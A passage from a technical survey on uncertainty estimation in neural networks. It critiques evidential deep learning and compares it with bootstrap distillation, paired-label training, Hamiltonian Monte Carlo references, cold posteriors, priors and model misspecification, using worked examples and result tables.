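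Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly what the common evidential losses lead to. (They are not the group that developed IVON.) They showed that several losses with different motivations have the same minimum. These include the 2019 version of Prior Networks, Posterior Network, and Belief Matching, a method based on variational inference. For a familiar input with label y, each amounts to minimising

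KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(α₀ + νe_y) )

Here α₀ is the list of prior parameters, usually all ones. Earlier it meant the sum of the network's outputs, which this section calls S. The list e_y has a 1 in the position of the label and 0 elsewhere. The user chooses ν, which plays the same role as τ in the Bayesian account by Liu and colleagues. The penalty that keeps the Dirichlet close to flat has weight λ = 1/ν.

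The logarithm of a Dirichlet density is linear in its parameters, apart from a constant. Averaging the loss over all the labels that occur at x therefore replaces e_y with its average, η(x), the list of true class probabilities at x. The network that minimises the loss outputs

Dir(α₀ + νη(x))

This formula does not include the size of the training set. With three classes, α₀ = (1,1,1) and ν = 10, an input whose true class probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives the output Dir(8,3,2). The parameters add up to 13, so the vacuity is 3/13, or 0.231. The table compares this with the result for a person who counts real draws that arrive in exactly those proportions.

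| Labels observed | Counting draws | Vacuity | Evidential network | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dir(8,3,2) | 0.231 | Dir(8,3,2) | 0.231 |
| 100 | Dir(71,21,11) | 0.029 | Dir(8,3,2) | 0.231 |
| 1,000 | Dir(701,201,101) | 0.003 | Dir(8,3,2) | 0.231 |

The class probabilities always add up to 1, so the Dirichlet parameters add up to 13 for every familiar input. A clear image gives Dir(11, 1, 1), and an image that could equally be any of the three classes gives Dir(4.33, 4.33, 4.33). The vacuity is 3/13 for both.

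The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum, but the total is the same for small samples. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) proved in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* that a network which minimises the loss exactly at every training example outputs α₀ + νe_y there. In the example this is Dir(11,1,1) or a reordering of it, so the network's vacuity on its training images would be 3/13 whether it was trained on 30 images or 30 million.

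The aleatoric part of the output also depends on ν, a training setting that should not affect an estimate of the noise in the data. In the example, the true label distribution has an entropy of 1.16 bits, while the average entropy under the network's Dirichlet is 1.23 bits with ν = 10 and 1.17 bits with ν = 100.

Not every evidential loss fits the formula. The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues, combined with a standard penalty, also has a target that does not depend on the sample size, but that target has no simple expression. The original Prior Network loss reverses the divergence and has a different minimum. The theorem does not cover the regression loss of Amini and colleagues, although Shen and colleagues cite work by Meinert and co-workers showing that its minimum is degenerate too.

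### Experiments, and a link to energy scores

Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on samples of different sizes and measured the networks' mutual information on a held-out test set. Test accuracy rose with sample size, while mutual information stayed almost constant, as the theorem predicts. They saw the same pattern on a toy problem with three clusters of points. Nobody could use such a score to decide whether a model needs more data.

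They also varied λ between 0.1 and 0.0001 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and measured how well the scores flagged images from four other sources. Smaller values of λ always gave better detection. At λ = 0.0001, ν is 10,000 and the target vacuity on familiar images is 10/10,010, or about 0.001, whatever the size of the training set. The best setting for detection therefore makes the network almost certain on familiar inputs, even if it was trained on few of them.

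To explain why the scores still work for detection, Shen and colleagues compare evidential training with an existing detection method based on energy. That method defines the energy of an input as

E(x) = −log Σ exp(logit_k)

and trains a classifier to have low energy on familiar inputs and high energy on examples of unfamiliar ones. If the Dirichlet parameters are the exponentials of the logits, the energy is −log S. In the three-class example, the evidential target for a familiar input is an energy of −log 13 = −2.56, and the flat Dirichlet has an energy of −log 3 = −1.10. Training with ν and unfamiliar examples pushes S towards these two values, much as energy training pushes towards two values that the designer picks.

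If this comparison is right, the Dirichlet mathematics should hardly matter. Shen and colleagues tested this by replacing the divergence with a plain squared error between log α and log(α₀ + νe_y), and detection stayed about as good. On the toy clusters, Belief Matching could not separate familiar regions from unfamiliar ones under either loss, because neither has a term for inputs outside the training set. Methods that trained on unfamiliar examples or modelled the density of the data could separate them.

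However, neither addition gave a clear advantage on real images. Results with unfamiliar training examples depended on the architecture, and removing batch normalisation improved them. Shen and colleagues plotted a two-dimensional feature space for Posterior Network and found high uncertainty in the empty regions, as intended. But the encoder had placed the unfamiliar images among the familiar ones, which is the feature collapse that Ulmer and colleagues describe.

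### Why a single label cannot settle the width

The choice of λ matters so much because the rest of the loss always favours a narrower distribution. Suppose again that the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet. Dir(7,2,1) has an average loss of 0.914 nats. Dir(70,20,10) has the same mean and a loss of 0.812, and the loss keeps falling towards 0.802 as the distribution narrows to a point. The same is true of any convex loss, so without a penalty the best output is a single point, whether the network was trained on ten examples or ten million. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman proved this in 2022 for the loss of Posterior Network.

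The same paper argued that a large λ stops the distribution from narrowing to a point, and that a small λ stops the uncertainty from falling steadily with the data. Shen and colleagues found an error in both proofs, which take the differential entropy of a point to be 0. It is minus infinity, because a uniform distribution of width w has entropy log w, which falls without limit as w shrinks to 0. With this corrected, the claim about small λ no longer holds, but the claim about large λ becomes stronger, since under their own theorem the distribution fails to narrow to a point for any positive λ. The objection is sound, and it strengthens the main criticism of evidential training.

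All of these results concern particular losses, and a better one might exist. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for a loss that makes honesty the best policy. Ordinary probability forecasts have such losses. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and who pays the log-loss, minimises the expected payment by announcing 70%. For a second-order forecast, let Q be the forecaster's real belief about the class probabilities π, and Q̂ the distribution that the forecaster announces. The expected loss is

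E_{π∼Q}( E_{y∼π}( L(Q̂, y) ) ) = Σ_y π̄_y · L(Q̂, y)

where π̄ is the mean of Q. The right-hand side depends on Q only through its mean. Dir(1,1,1) and Dir(10,10,10) have the same mean, so the announcement with the lowest expected loss is the same for a forecaster who knows nothing and for one who has good evidence that the classes are equally likely. No loss can make the honest answer uniquely best for both. Bengs and colleagues developed the general theory for classification and regression, and concluded that no meaningful loss seems to give the right incentive.

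Shen and colleagues reply that this result has limited scope, because evidential methods minimise a divergence between two distributions. This objection holds when the target distribution comes from a source other than single labels, such as an ensemble. It fails for the standard losses, because the divergence from Dir(α₀ + νe_y) is a function of the predicted distribution and one label, and so is one of the losses that Bengs and colleagues consider.

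### Comparison with retrained networks

These arguments show that the width of an evidential output does not come from the data, but they don't establish what the width should be. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing an evidential network with many ordinary networks, each trained on a separate training set of size N drawn from the same source. The evidential network should match the distribution of their predictions at x.

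This reference is frequentist and needs no prior over weights, but it behaves much like a posterior. In the one-weight model, retraining with the usual penalty gives θ̂ = nȳ/(1 + n), whose variance across training sets is n/(1 + n)². That is 0.09 for nine observations and 0.0099 for 99, close to the exact posterior variances of 0.1 and 0.01. Jürgens and colleagues do not present the reference as the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser.

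They proved that evidential losses without a penalty fail to match this reference in two ways. Some losses score the averaged prediction, as in the regression method of Amini and colleagues. For Dirichlet outputs, these losses leave the distribution's width undetermined, as ordinary cross-entropy training does. Other losses score each list of class probabilities and average the scores, and these can reach their minimum when the distribution shrinks to a single point.

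A penalty makes the problem better behaved. Jürgens and colleagues show that adding it is equivalent to fixing the total uncertainty over all the training points at a level, called the uncertainty budget, that λ determines. Their theorem about the penalised losses proves only that some value of λ gives the wrong answer at some input. The formula from Shen and colleagues fills much of this gap, because no fixed ν can match a reference that narrows as N grows.

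In the simulation, the probability of a yes-or-no label is 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), where x is a single number. Jürgens and colleagues drew training points with x between 0 and 0.5, in samples of 100, 500 and 1,000, and resampled the data 100 times to build the reference. Without a penalty, the averaged-score networks gave very narrow bands. With a penalty of λ = 0.01, the bands widened but still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data. The distance from the reference stayed fairly large for every λ they tried from 0 to 0.5.

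They also trained 40 networks from different random starts on the same 1,000 examples. With the loss that scores the averaged prediction, the parameters varied widely between runs, and adding a penalty greatly reduced the variation. With the loss that averages the scores of individual predictions, and no penalty, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. The reported uncertainty therefore also depended on when training stopped.

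### Scores that only rank inputs

Many uses of uncertainty only require ranking inputs. For example, a method can flag unfamiliar images if it scores them higher than familiar ones, even if the size of the score is meaningless. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains why evidential methods do well at such tasks, and suggest that the scores may act as estimates of data density in feature space.

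Some users of evidential learning accept the criticism but still use the method. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, model the probability that someone clicks on a search result as the chance that they look at its position times the chance that the item attracts them. Their network outputs a distribution for each factor but keeps no distribution over models. They show that the likelihood is highest when every distribution shrinks to a point, so their training has the flaw that critics describe. They nevertheless cite Meinert and co-workers, who defend evidential learning as a useful heuristic that gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty.

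The defence is reasonable for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, though the losses do not guarantee the ordering. It is much weaker for comparing familiar inputs with each other. Under the theorem, a network trained on 5,000 pictures of cats and 20 of lynxes has the same target vacuity for both animals, although it has far less evidence about lynxes. Choosing which data to label next requires this comparison. A fixed threshold, such as sending every case with a vacuity above 0.2 to a doctor, also has no stable meaning if vacuity changes with ν.

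### Counts tied to the density of the data

Carlotti and colleagues try to give the size a meaning without using several models. They first explain that the standard size has none because, in the variational account of evidential training, each input has its own class probabilities, unrelated to those of any other input. As a result, 1,000 similar images cannot add up to more evidence than one.

Their repair replaces ν with the number of training examples one would expect to find near x. If p(x) is the density of the inputs and n the size of the training set, the parameters become

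α_k = 1 + n · p(x) · p(k | x)

An ordinary classifier supplies p(k | x) and a separate density model supplies p(x). Each class's count is the product of n, p(x) and p(k | x). With n = 1,000, a density of 0.05 and the class probabilities of the earlier example, the counts are 35, 10 and 5. Adding 1 to each gives Dir(36,11,6), with a vacuity of 3/53, or 0.057. Ten times as much data lowers the vacuity to 0.006. Where the density is near zero, the output stays close to Dir(1,1,1). Carlotti and colleagues proved that the distribution narrows to the true class probabilities as n grows, if the classifier and the density model both converge to the truth.

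By Bayes' rule, these counts equal Posterior Network's N_k · p(z | k) if the densities describe the same space. Unlike Posterior Network, the new method trains the classifier and a single density model separately, so it also works with classifiers such as random forests.

The table gives the AUROC for flagging unfamiliar inputs, in percent. The last row uses light spectra from a telescope survey.

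| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Density counts | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | Standard evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Japanese characters | 99.97 | 98.3 | 98.0 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.6 | 96.3 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 88.3 | 75.9 |
| Galaxies and quasars | Stars | 67.9 | 74.3 | 49.7 | 49.3 |

Density counts need only a single pass and roughly match the ensemble on CIFAR-10, but they do worse than it on the telescope data, which had few training examples for estimating a density. The standard evidential network is a weak baseline here. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was only 75% and varied a great deal between runs. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with a similar loss scored about 96% on the same pair of CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Differences in architecture, penalty weight and training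 probably explain much of that gap, which is a reason to distrust any single comparison with evidential baselines.

Removing the method's density model reduced detection to about 50%, the same as guessing. Removing the factor n, which makes uncertainty fall as data grows, left accuracy and AUROC unchanged but made the predicted probabilities on familiar images far too vague. A benchmark that measures only accuracy and detection therefore cannot show whether a method's uncertainty falls as data grows.

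The counts also depend on the units of the inputs, because density does. If a density of 0.05 per centimetre gives 50 counts, the same data in millimetres have a density of 0.005 and give 5 counts, which raises the vacuity from 0.057 to 0.375. The effect multiplies across dimensions, and the digit experiment estimated a density over every pixel. Carlotti and colleagues varied a scale factor on the density and report that their results are robust, but the absolute number of counts still depends partly on convention.

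This repair does not restore a distribution over models, because the classifier and the density model are both point estimates. As with the feature density of Mukhoti and colleagues, the uncertainty does not depend on whether other equally good classifiers would make different predictions.

### Distilling many networks into one

Shen and colleagues attribute the whole problem to the missing weight posterior. When a delta function replaces it, the data don't determine how wide the distribution over class probabilities at x should be, so the designer has to invent a target. They propose restoring a distribution over models during training and keeping a single network for prediction.

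Their method, Bootstrap Distillation, has three stages:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the training data.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset.
3. Train one network to output a Dirichlet that fits the 100 predictions for each training input.

As the data grow, the 100 classifiers should agree more closely on familiar inputs, and the Dirichlet should narrow. In the experiments, the mutual information of the distilled network did fall steadily as the training set grew. But the method's uncertainty may still be too small, because the 80% subsets overlap so much. For a simple average of n labels, the variance between these subsets is only a quarter of the variance between fresh datasets of size n.

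Earlier distillation methods used other sources of variation. Malinin and co-workers used the random initializations of an ordinary ensemble, and another method used repeated dropout passes through a single network. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, mutual information had the following AUROC values, in percent.

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Networks trained beforehand |
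|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensoy and colleagues' approach | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 | 0 |
| Belief Matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 0 |
| Distilled dropout passes | 89.1 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 1 |
| Distilled ensemble | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 | 100 |
| Bootstrap Distillation | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 | 100 |

Averaged over the four sets, Bootstrap Distillation scores 94.9% and Belief Matching 94.3%, a small gain for training 100 extra networks. Shen and colleagues report a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100, where performance also improved as they raised the number of classifiers from 5 to 100. The stronger reason to choose Bootstrap Distillation is that its uncertainty responds to the amount of data.

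Distillation is not the only way to use several networks. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, drop evidential training, which they found fragile. In one of their runs with many classes and little data, the evidence grew for every class at once and accuracy collapsed to chance. They instead train an ensemble of ordinary classifiers and, for each input, compute the Dirichlet with the same mean and variance as the ensemble's predictions. With two classes, mean m and variance v, the total of the parameters is

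S = m(1 − m)/v − 1

If three networks give class A probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, then m = 0.5, v = 0.0067 and S = 36.5. The width now measures disagreement between networks. They found that it worked as well as or better than evidential outputs for deciding which inputs to decline. This method restores the full distribution over models, along with the computation it requires, because every prediction uses the whole ensemble.

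One could also train several evidential networks and average their Dirichlets, which adds a distribution over weights. This restores model uncertainty but does not pass the test by itself. Every network trained with the standard loss has the same target, so with enough data each one outputs Dir(8,3,2) in the three-class example, and so does their average, which leaves the vacuity at 3/13. The disagreement between the networks does shrink as data grows, so epistemic uncertainty would have to be measured by that disagreement instead of by the width of the Dirichlets. Distilling ordinary classifiers avoids the problem because they have no artificial width.

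### Two labels for the same input

The argument about honest forecasts depends on seeing only one label per input. Suppose one coin is fair and another is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. A single toss comes up heads with probability one half for either coin, so it cannot separate them. Two tosses of the same coin can, because the results match half the time for the fair coin and always for the other.

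Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use this idea to train a network on pairs of independent labels for the same input, such as the answers of two annotators. The network outputs a probability for every pair, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. At prediction time, the quantity of interest is

V(y | x) = p(y, y | x) − p(y | x)²

This is how much more often the network expects two matching labels than it would if the labels were independent.

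Suppose that a network cannot tell two equally common kinds of image apart. Annotators label an image A with probability 0.9 if it is of one kind and 0.1 if it is of the other, so the network's best prediction for A is 0.5. Two independent labels of the same image are both A with probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, so V = 0.41 − 0.5² = 0.16. This is the variance of the true probability, which is 0.4 away from the prediction for both kinds. If every image had a probability of 0.5, both labels would be A a quarter of the time, and V would be 0.

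The paper's title refers to another way to interpret the same number. A student who does not know an answer gains by looking at someone else's, while an expert has no need to. When the network in the example is given one annotator's choice of A, its probability that the other also chose A rises from 0.5 to 0.82, and the size of this increase measures its model uncertainty.

Johnson and colleagues proved that a network is calibrated on pairs exactly when its predicted mean and variance match those of the true class probabilities across the inputs it cannot distinguish. This property, which they call second-order calibration, also gives a confidence interval. If the predicted variance V is 0.0001, the true probability is within 0.045 of the prediction for at least 95% of those inputs.

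*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a weaker requirement for yes-or-no labels, called epistemic calibration. Among all inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the proportion of positive labels must equal that distribution's mean. A network that outputs the correct frequencies with zero width also passes, so passing is no evidence that the width is right.

To compare methods, Johnson and colleagues used CIFAR-10 test images that had each been labelled by more than 50 people, so the true label distribution was approximately known. After pretraining the networks on other labels, they trained or adjusted them on half of these images and tested them on the other half. They also made a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels. A good method should predict a variance close to its actual squared error.

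| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Harder version: predicted | Harder version: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Trained on pairs, distance-aware architecture | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The evidential network was also less accurate than the rest, at 88.5% against about 94%, so part of its large error comes from poor predictions. The ensemble's result is more troubling for the Bayesian methods, because its squared error nearly tripled on the harder version while its predicted variance did not change. In a one-dimensional example with plenty of data, an ensemble and a Gaussian process also became highly confident in a region that they fitted badly. They missed the uncertainty about the model class, which, as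 Ulmer and colleagues note, the usual methods cannot estimate. By contrast, the uncertainty of a calibrated pair-trained network falls only as far as its error does.

The approach extends to outputs longer than a single label. Johnson and colleagues trained a language model with 19 million parameters to make true statements about requested digits of π, using two sampled answers for each question. They compared the probability of an answer before and after showing the model that same answer. For a calibrated model, the ratio of these probabilities gives an upper bound on the rate of false statements, and the observed rate was usually below that bound. The ratio cannot exceed 1 if the model is calibrated, but the model was not calibrated on some malformed answers, where the ratio rose above 1 and in rare cases reached 10,000.

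In general, the method's weak point is calibration. On the small image dataset, the networks sometimes overfitted and gave negative variances, so Johnson and colleagues added a small penalty to discourage negative variances. The guarantees are therefore weakest when data are scarce, which is when epistemic uncertainty matters most. For yes-or-no labels, a held-out set of paired labels can correct the intervals even if the network is miscalibrated.

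*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends the idea to regression, where the predicted correlation between two answers measures epistemic uncertainty. It also confirms that a model trained on one answer per input can estimate only the total uncertainty. Paired training still uses one network rather than a distribution over weights, but the extra information has to come from the data. Two radiologists can provide it by reading the same scan independently, whereas a patient's survival after an operation gives only one label.

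## Is the weight posterior worth approximating?

The main criticism of evidential training is that the width of its output, unlike that of a weight posterior, does not come from the data. This favours Bayesian methods only if the distributions they compute resemble the posterior and the posterior itself predicts well. Sceptics doubt both. To check, researchers need samples very close to the exact posterior of a realistic network, and the standard way to get them is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

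### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

This method treats a setting of the weights as the position of a particle that slides without friction over the surface of the training loss J(θ). The particle has a momentum m for each weight, and its energy is J(θ) plus the sum of m²/2 over the weights. To produce one sample:

1. Draw a new momentum for every weight from N(0, 1).
2. Move the particle in many small steps of size ε. Each step adds −(ε/2)·J′(θ) to m, then εm to θ, then −(ε/2)·J′(θ) to m again at the new θ.
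3. Compare the energy at the end with the energy at the start. If it fell, keep the new θ. If it rose by d, keep the new θ with probability exp(−d), and otherwise repeat the old one.

Exact sliding would conserve energy, so the test in the last step only corrects the error from moving in finite steps. In the long run, the samples follow the exact posterior.

In the one-weight model, J′(θ) = 10θ − 18. Starting from θ = 1 and m = 1 with ε = 0.1, the first step moves θ to 1.14 and m to 1.73, and the energy goes from 3.70 to 3.67. The particle oscillates around 1.8. After a quarter of an oscillation, its position depends only on its initial momentum, so the new sample is independent of the old one. This takes about five steps. Langevin dynamics needed about 19 because it adds fresh noise at every step and so wanders.

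This method takes an enormous amount of computation on a real network, because every step needs the gradient over the whole training set. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran it on 512 of Google's specialised chips. Their main network was a 20-layer ResNet trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, and used no data augmentation (training on randomly flipped or cropped copies of the images). Each sample took 70,248 steps, so three chains of 290 samples each needed about 61 million passes through the data, while ordinary training of a similar network takes about 200. They offer the samples as a reference for judging methods that need less computation and don't recommend the procedure for practical use.

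### How close the cheap methods come

Izmailov and colleagues compared each method's averaged predictions with those of the reference. Agreement is the share of test images on which both choose the same class. Total variation is the share of probability that must move between classes to turn one prediction into the other. The researchers also used test images corrupted in 16 ways, such as by noise or blur, at five intensities. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo row compares one chain with the other two combined, so it shows roughly the best match one could expect.

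| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Langevin dynamics with batches | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
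| Cyclical sampler with momentum | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |

An ordinary network agrees with the reference on 85.5% of clean images, and separate runs of the reference agree with each other on 94.0%. Mean-field variational inference closes 38% of that gap, the deep ensemble 71% and the cyclical sampler 84%. On corrupted images these shares fall to 25%, 52% and 64%. Wild and colleagues proved that deep ensembles do not sample from the posterior, yet the ensemble came closer to it than mean-field variational inference, which is designed to approximate it.

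The reference also has limits. Izmailov and colleagues checked convergence with a ratio that compares the spread of all chains pooled with the spread inside each chain, where 1 means the chains match. The ratio was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but very large for some individual weights. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the same samples and found that the accuracy of the three chains differed by up to 8% on some corruptions, more than it varied within a chain, so the reference is less certain on corrupted images than on clean ones. Sommer and Rügamer add that the computing budget limited the original study to a few chains, and that later work on the same kinds of model emphasises running many in parallel.

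Researchers still use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a yardstick. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adopts it as the "gold standard" for judging variational inference and ensembles, and Gillis and Trappenberg conclude from the 2021 study that approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from the posterior. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports that sampling gave better predictions and uncertainty estimates than variational and other optimisation-based methods on small regression tasks and on CIFAR-10. These results don't show that sampling matches the exact posterior.

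### Good on clean images, poor on corrupted ones

The near-exact posterior had higher accuracy and a better log-likelihood than the 50-network ensemble on clean data from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. With softmax confidence as the score for detecting house numbers as unfamiliar inputs, the posterior reached an AUROC of 88% and the ensemble 85%. But a method that measures distance in the feature space of a single network reached 99%.

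On corrupted images, the posterior was the least accurate method in the table, slightly behind a single ordinary network. The samplers that matched it most closely were also less robust than the cruder Langevin sampler. These results weaken the case for Bayesian methods, which people often recommend for such conditions. Some of the robustness of approximations that need less compute may also come from their errors.

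### The cold posterior effect

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported that the posterior predicted worse than ordinary training even on clean data. They sampled from

p_T(θ | D) ∝ ( p(D | θ) p(θ) )^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a smaller T gives a sharper, "cold" one. In the one-weight model, T = 0.1 changes the posterior from N(1.8, 0.1) to N(1.8, 0.01). This is the posterior that would result from counting each of the nine observations ten times and dividing the prior variance by ten.

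On CIFAR-10, accuracy and log-likelihood improved greatly once the temperature T fell below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the averaged predictions were better than both those at T = 1 and those of a single ordinary network. A text classifier trained on film reviews did best with T between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many published variational methods multiplied the divergence from the prior by factors between 1/2 and 1/100,000, which overcounts the data in a similar way. They knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1, and they asked what use more accurate approximations would be if the true posterior is poor.

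Their checks suggested that a faulty sampler was probably not the cause of the cold posterior effect. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior, where T = 1 must be best on average, their sampler matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and showed no such effect. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect on real data, and the effect was stronger in larger networks.

Izmailov and colleagues reran the code without data augmentation, and the effect disappeared. They explain that flipped and cropped copies act as extra data, but the usual likelihood counts each image once, so some sharpening of the posterior may be justified. Augmentation cannot explain the effect in the film-review model of Wenzel and colleagues, which used none. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Izmailov and colleagues' film-review model was more accurate at T = 1 than at any other temperature they tried. One possible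 cause of the difference is the prior on each weight, which had a variance of 1 in the runs by Wenzel and colleagues and 1/40 in the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs.

The labels may have a similar effect. If a dataset keeps an image only when four people agree on its class, the label carries the evidence of four people, but the likelihood counts it once. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the cold posterior effect with each of the three factors in its title on its own. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that, whatever its cause, the effect appears only when the posterior at T = 1 underfits the data.

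Approximate inference can also produce the cold posterior effect. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested several methods on three image datasets without data augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. Mean-field variational inference still did clearly better at low temperatures, while results for the Laplace approximation varied from case to case. They cite earlier work showing that mean-field methods can overestimate the variance of predictions, which cooling offsets.

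In the earlier example of two correlated weights, the mean-field approximation gave their difference a variance of 0.38 instead of 0.2. A temperature of 0.53 would correct that, but it would also lower the variance of their sum from 0.38 to 0.2, when it should be 3.8. A temperature tuned on validation data can improve accuracy and still make the network more overconfident elsewhere, because those data mostly test predictions that the training data determine well.

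The evidence therefore does not show that the exact posterior at T = 1 is poor, at least on clean data with a likelihood that matches how the data arose. But most practitioners use augmentation and approximations that need little compute, and the best temperature for them is often below 1. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing it on validation data. The size of the model uncertainty then depends on a tuned setting. Critics make the same complaint about evidential networks, but the uncertainty from a tempered posterior still responds to the amount of data.

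### Dependence on the prior

The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce. In the one-weight model, a single observation with label 2 turns the prior N(0, 1) into the posterior N(1, 0.5) and the prior N(0, 100) into N(1.98, 0.99). After 99 observations, both posteriors have a mean close to 2 and a variance of 0.01. But even a network trained on plenty of data can receive inputs far from all of its training inputs. In the infinite-width limit, the variance at such inputs is the prior variance k(x, x), so the uncertainty there comes from an assumption, the choice of prior.

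The usual prior, an independent Gaussian for each weight, can produce odd predictions before training. Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for their ResNet from N(0, 1) and ran the CIFAR-10 training images through each network. A typical network put nearly all the images into the same few classes. Changing the prior variance did not remove the cold posterior effect.

Other results suggest that the choice among simple priors matters little for predictions. On film reviews, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached 86.6% accuracy with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. Cheng and colleagues compared four prior families and found that the inference method and the temperature mattered more than the choice of family. They did not tune the priors' scales, and they contrast their result with earlier work in which Fortuin and colleagues sampled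 more accurately and improved performance by matching the prior to the architecture. A crude approximation may hide differences between priors. Sommer and Rügamer defend the simple Gaussian as a useful regulariser in networks with more weights than data.

*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) makes a more basic objection, that no single probability distribution can express ignorance. Someone who says the chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1/52 has assumed a complete deck. If cards might be missing or duplicated, a Bayesian must still assign a probability to every possible deck before seeing any cards.

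A flat prior does not avoid the problem, because it depends on which quantity is given the flat prior. If a probability θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then θ² has a 50% chance of being below 0.25, but a flat prior on θ² would make that chance 25%. Manchingal and colleagues make this complaint about Jeffreys priors, which statisticians designed to avoid it. They propose representing ignorance with a set of distributions, which gives a wide range of probabilities.

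They are right that every prior involves some assumption. They also claim that Bayesian averaging erases epistemic uncertainty, but this is true only if we keep nothing but the average. Mutual information can still measure that uncertainty because it compares the predictions before averaging them.

### When no weight setting fits the truth

Model uncertainty leaves out the possibility that every available weight setting is wrong. Suppose the true relation is y = 2x² plus noise with a variance of 1, but the model is y = θx with the same noise and a N(0, 1) prior on θ. With 99 observations at x = 1 that average 2, the posterior is N(1.98, 0.01). At x = 3 the model predicts 5.94 with a standard deviation of 1.04, but the true average is 18. More data at x = 1 would narrow the posterior and leave the prediction near 6. *DEUP* (2021) and *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*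 (2022) both point out that the spread of a posterior does not include this kind of error.

One reply is that large networks can represent almost any function. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, answer that flexible networks are still biased, because training on finite data requires regularisation, and a prior is one form of it. They also show where the bias ends up. If a network predicts both a mean and a noise variance, the variance it learns is on average

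(f(x) − f̂(x))² + σ²(x)

where f is the true mean, f̂ the predicted mean and σ² the true noise. If the true noise is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the network reports a noise of 0.26. It presents an error that better training could fix as noise that nothing can reduce.

They tested this on a curve that oscillates rapidly with little noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. A deep ensemble failed to fit the oscillations and estimated high aleatoric but low epistemic uncertainty there. They then built a reference by retraining on 20 fresh datasets, with 10 random starts for each. The table gives the average epistemic variance for each method.

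| Method | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on fresh data (reference) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |

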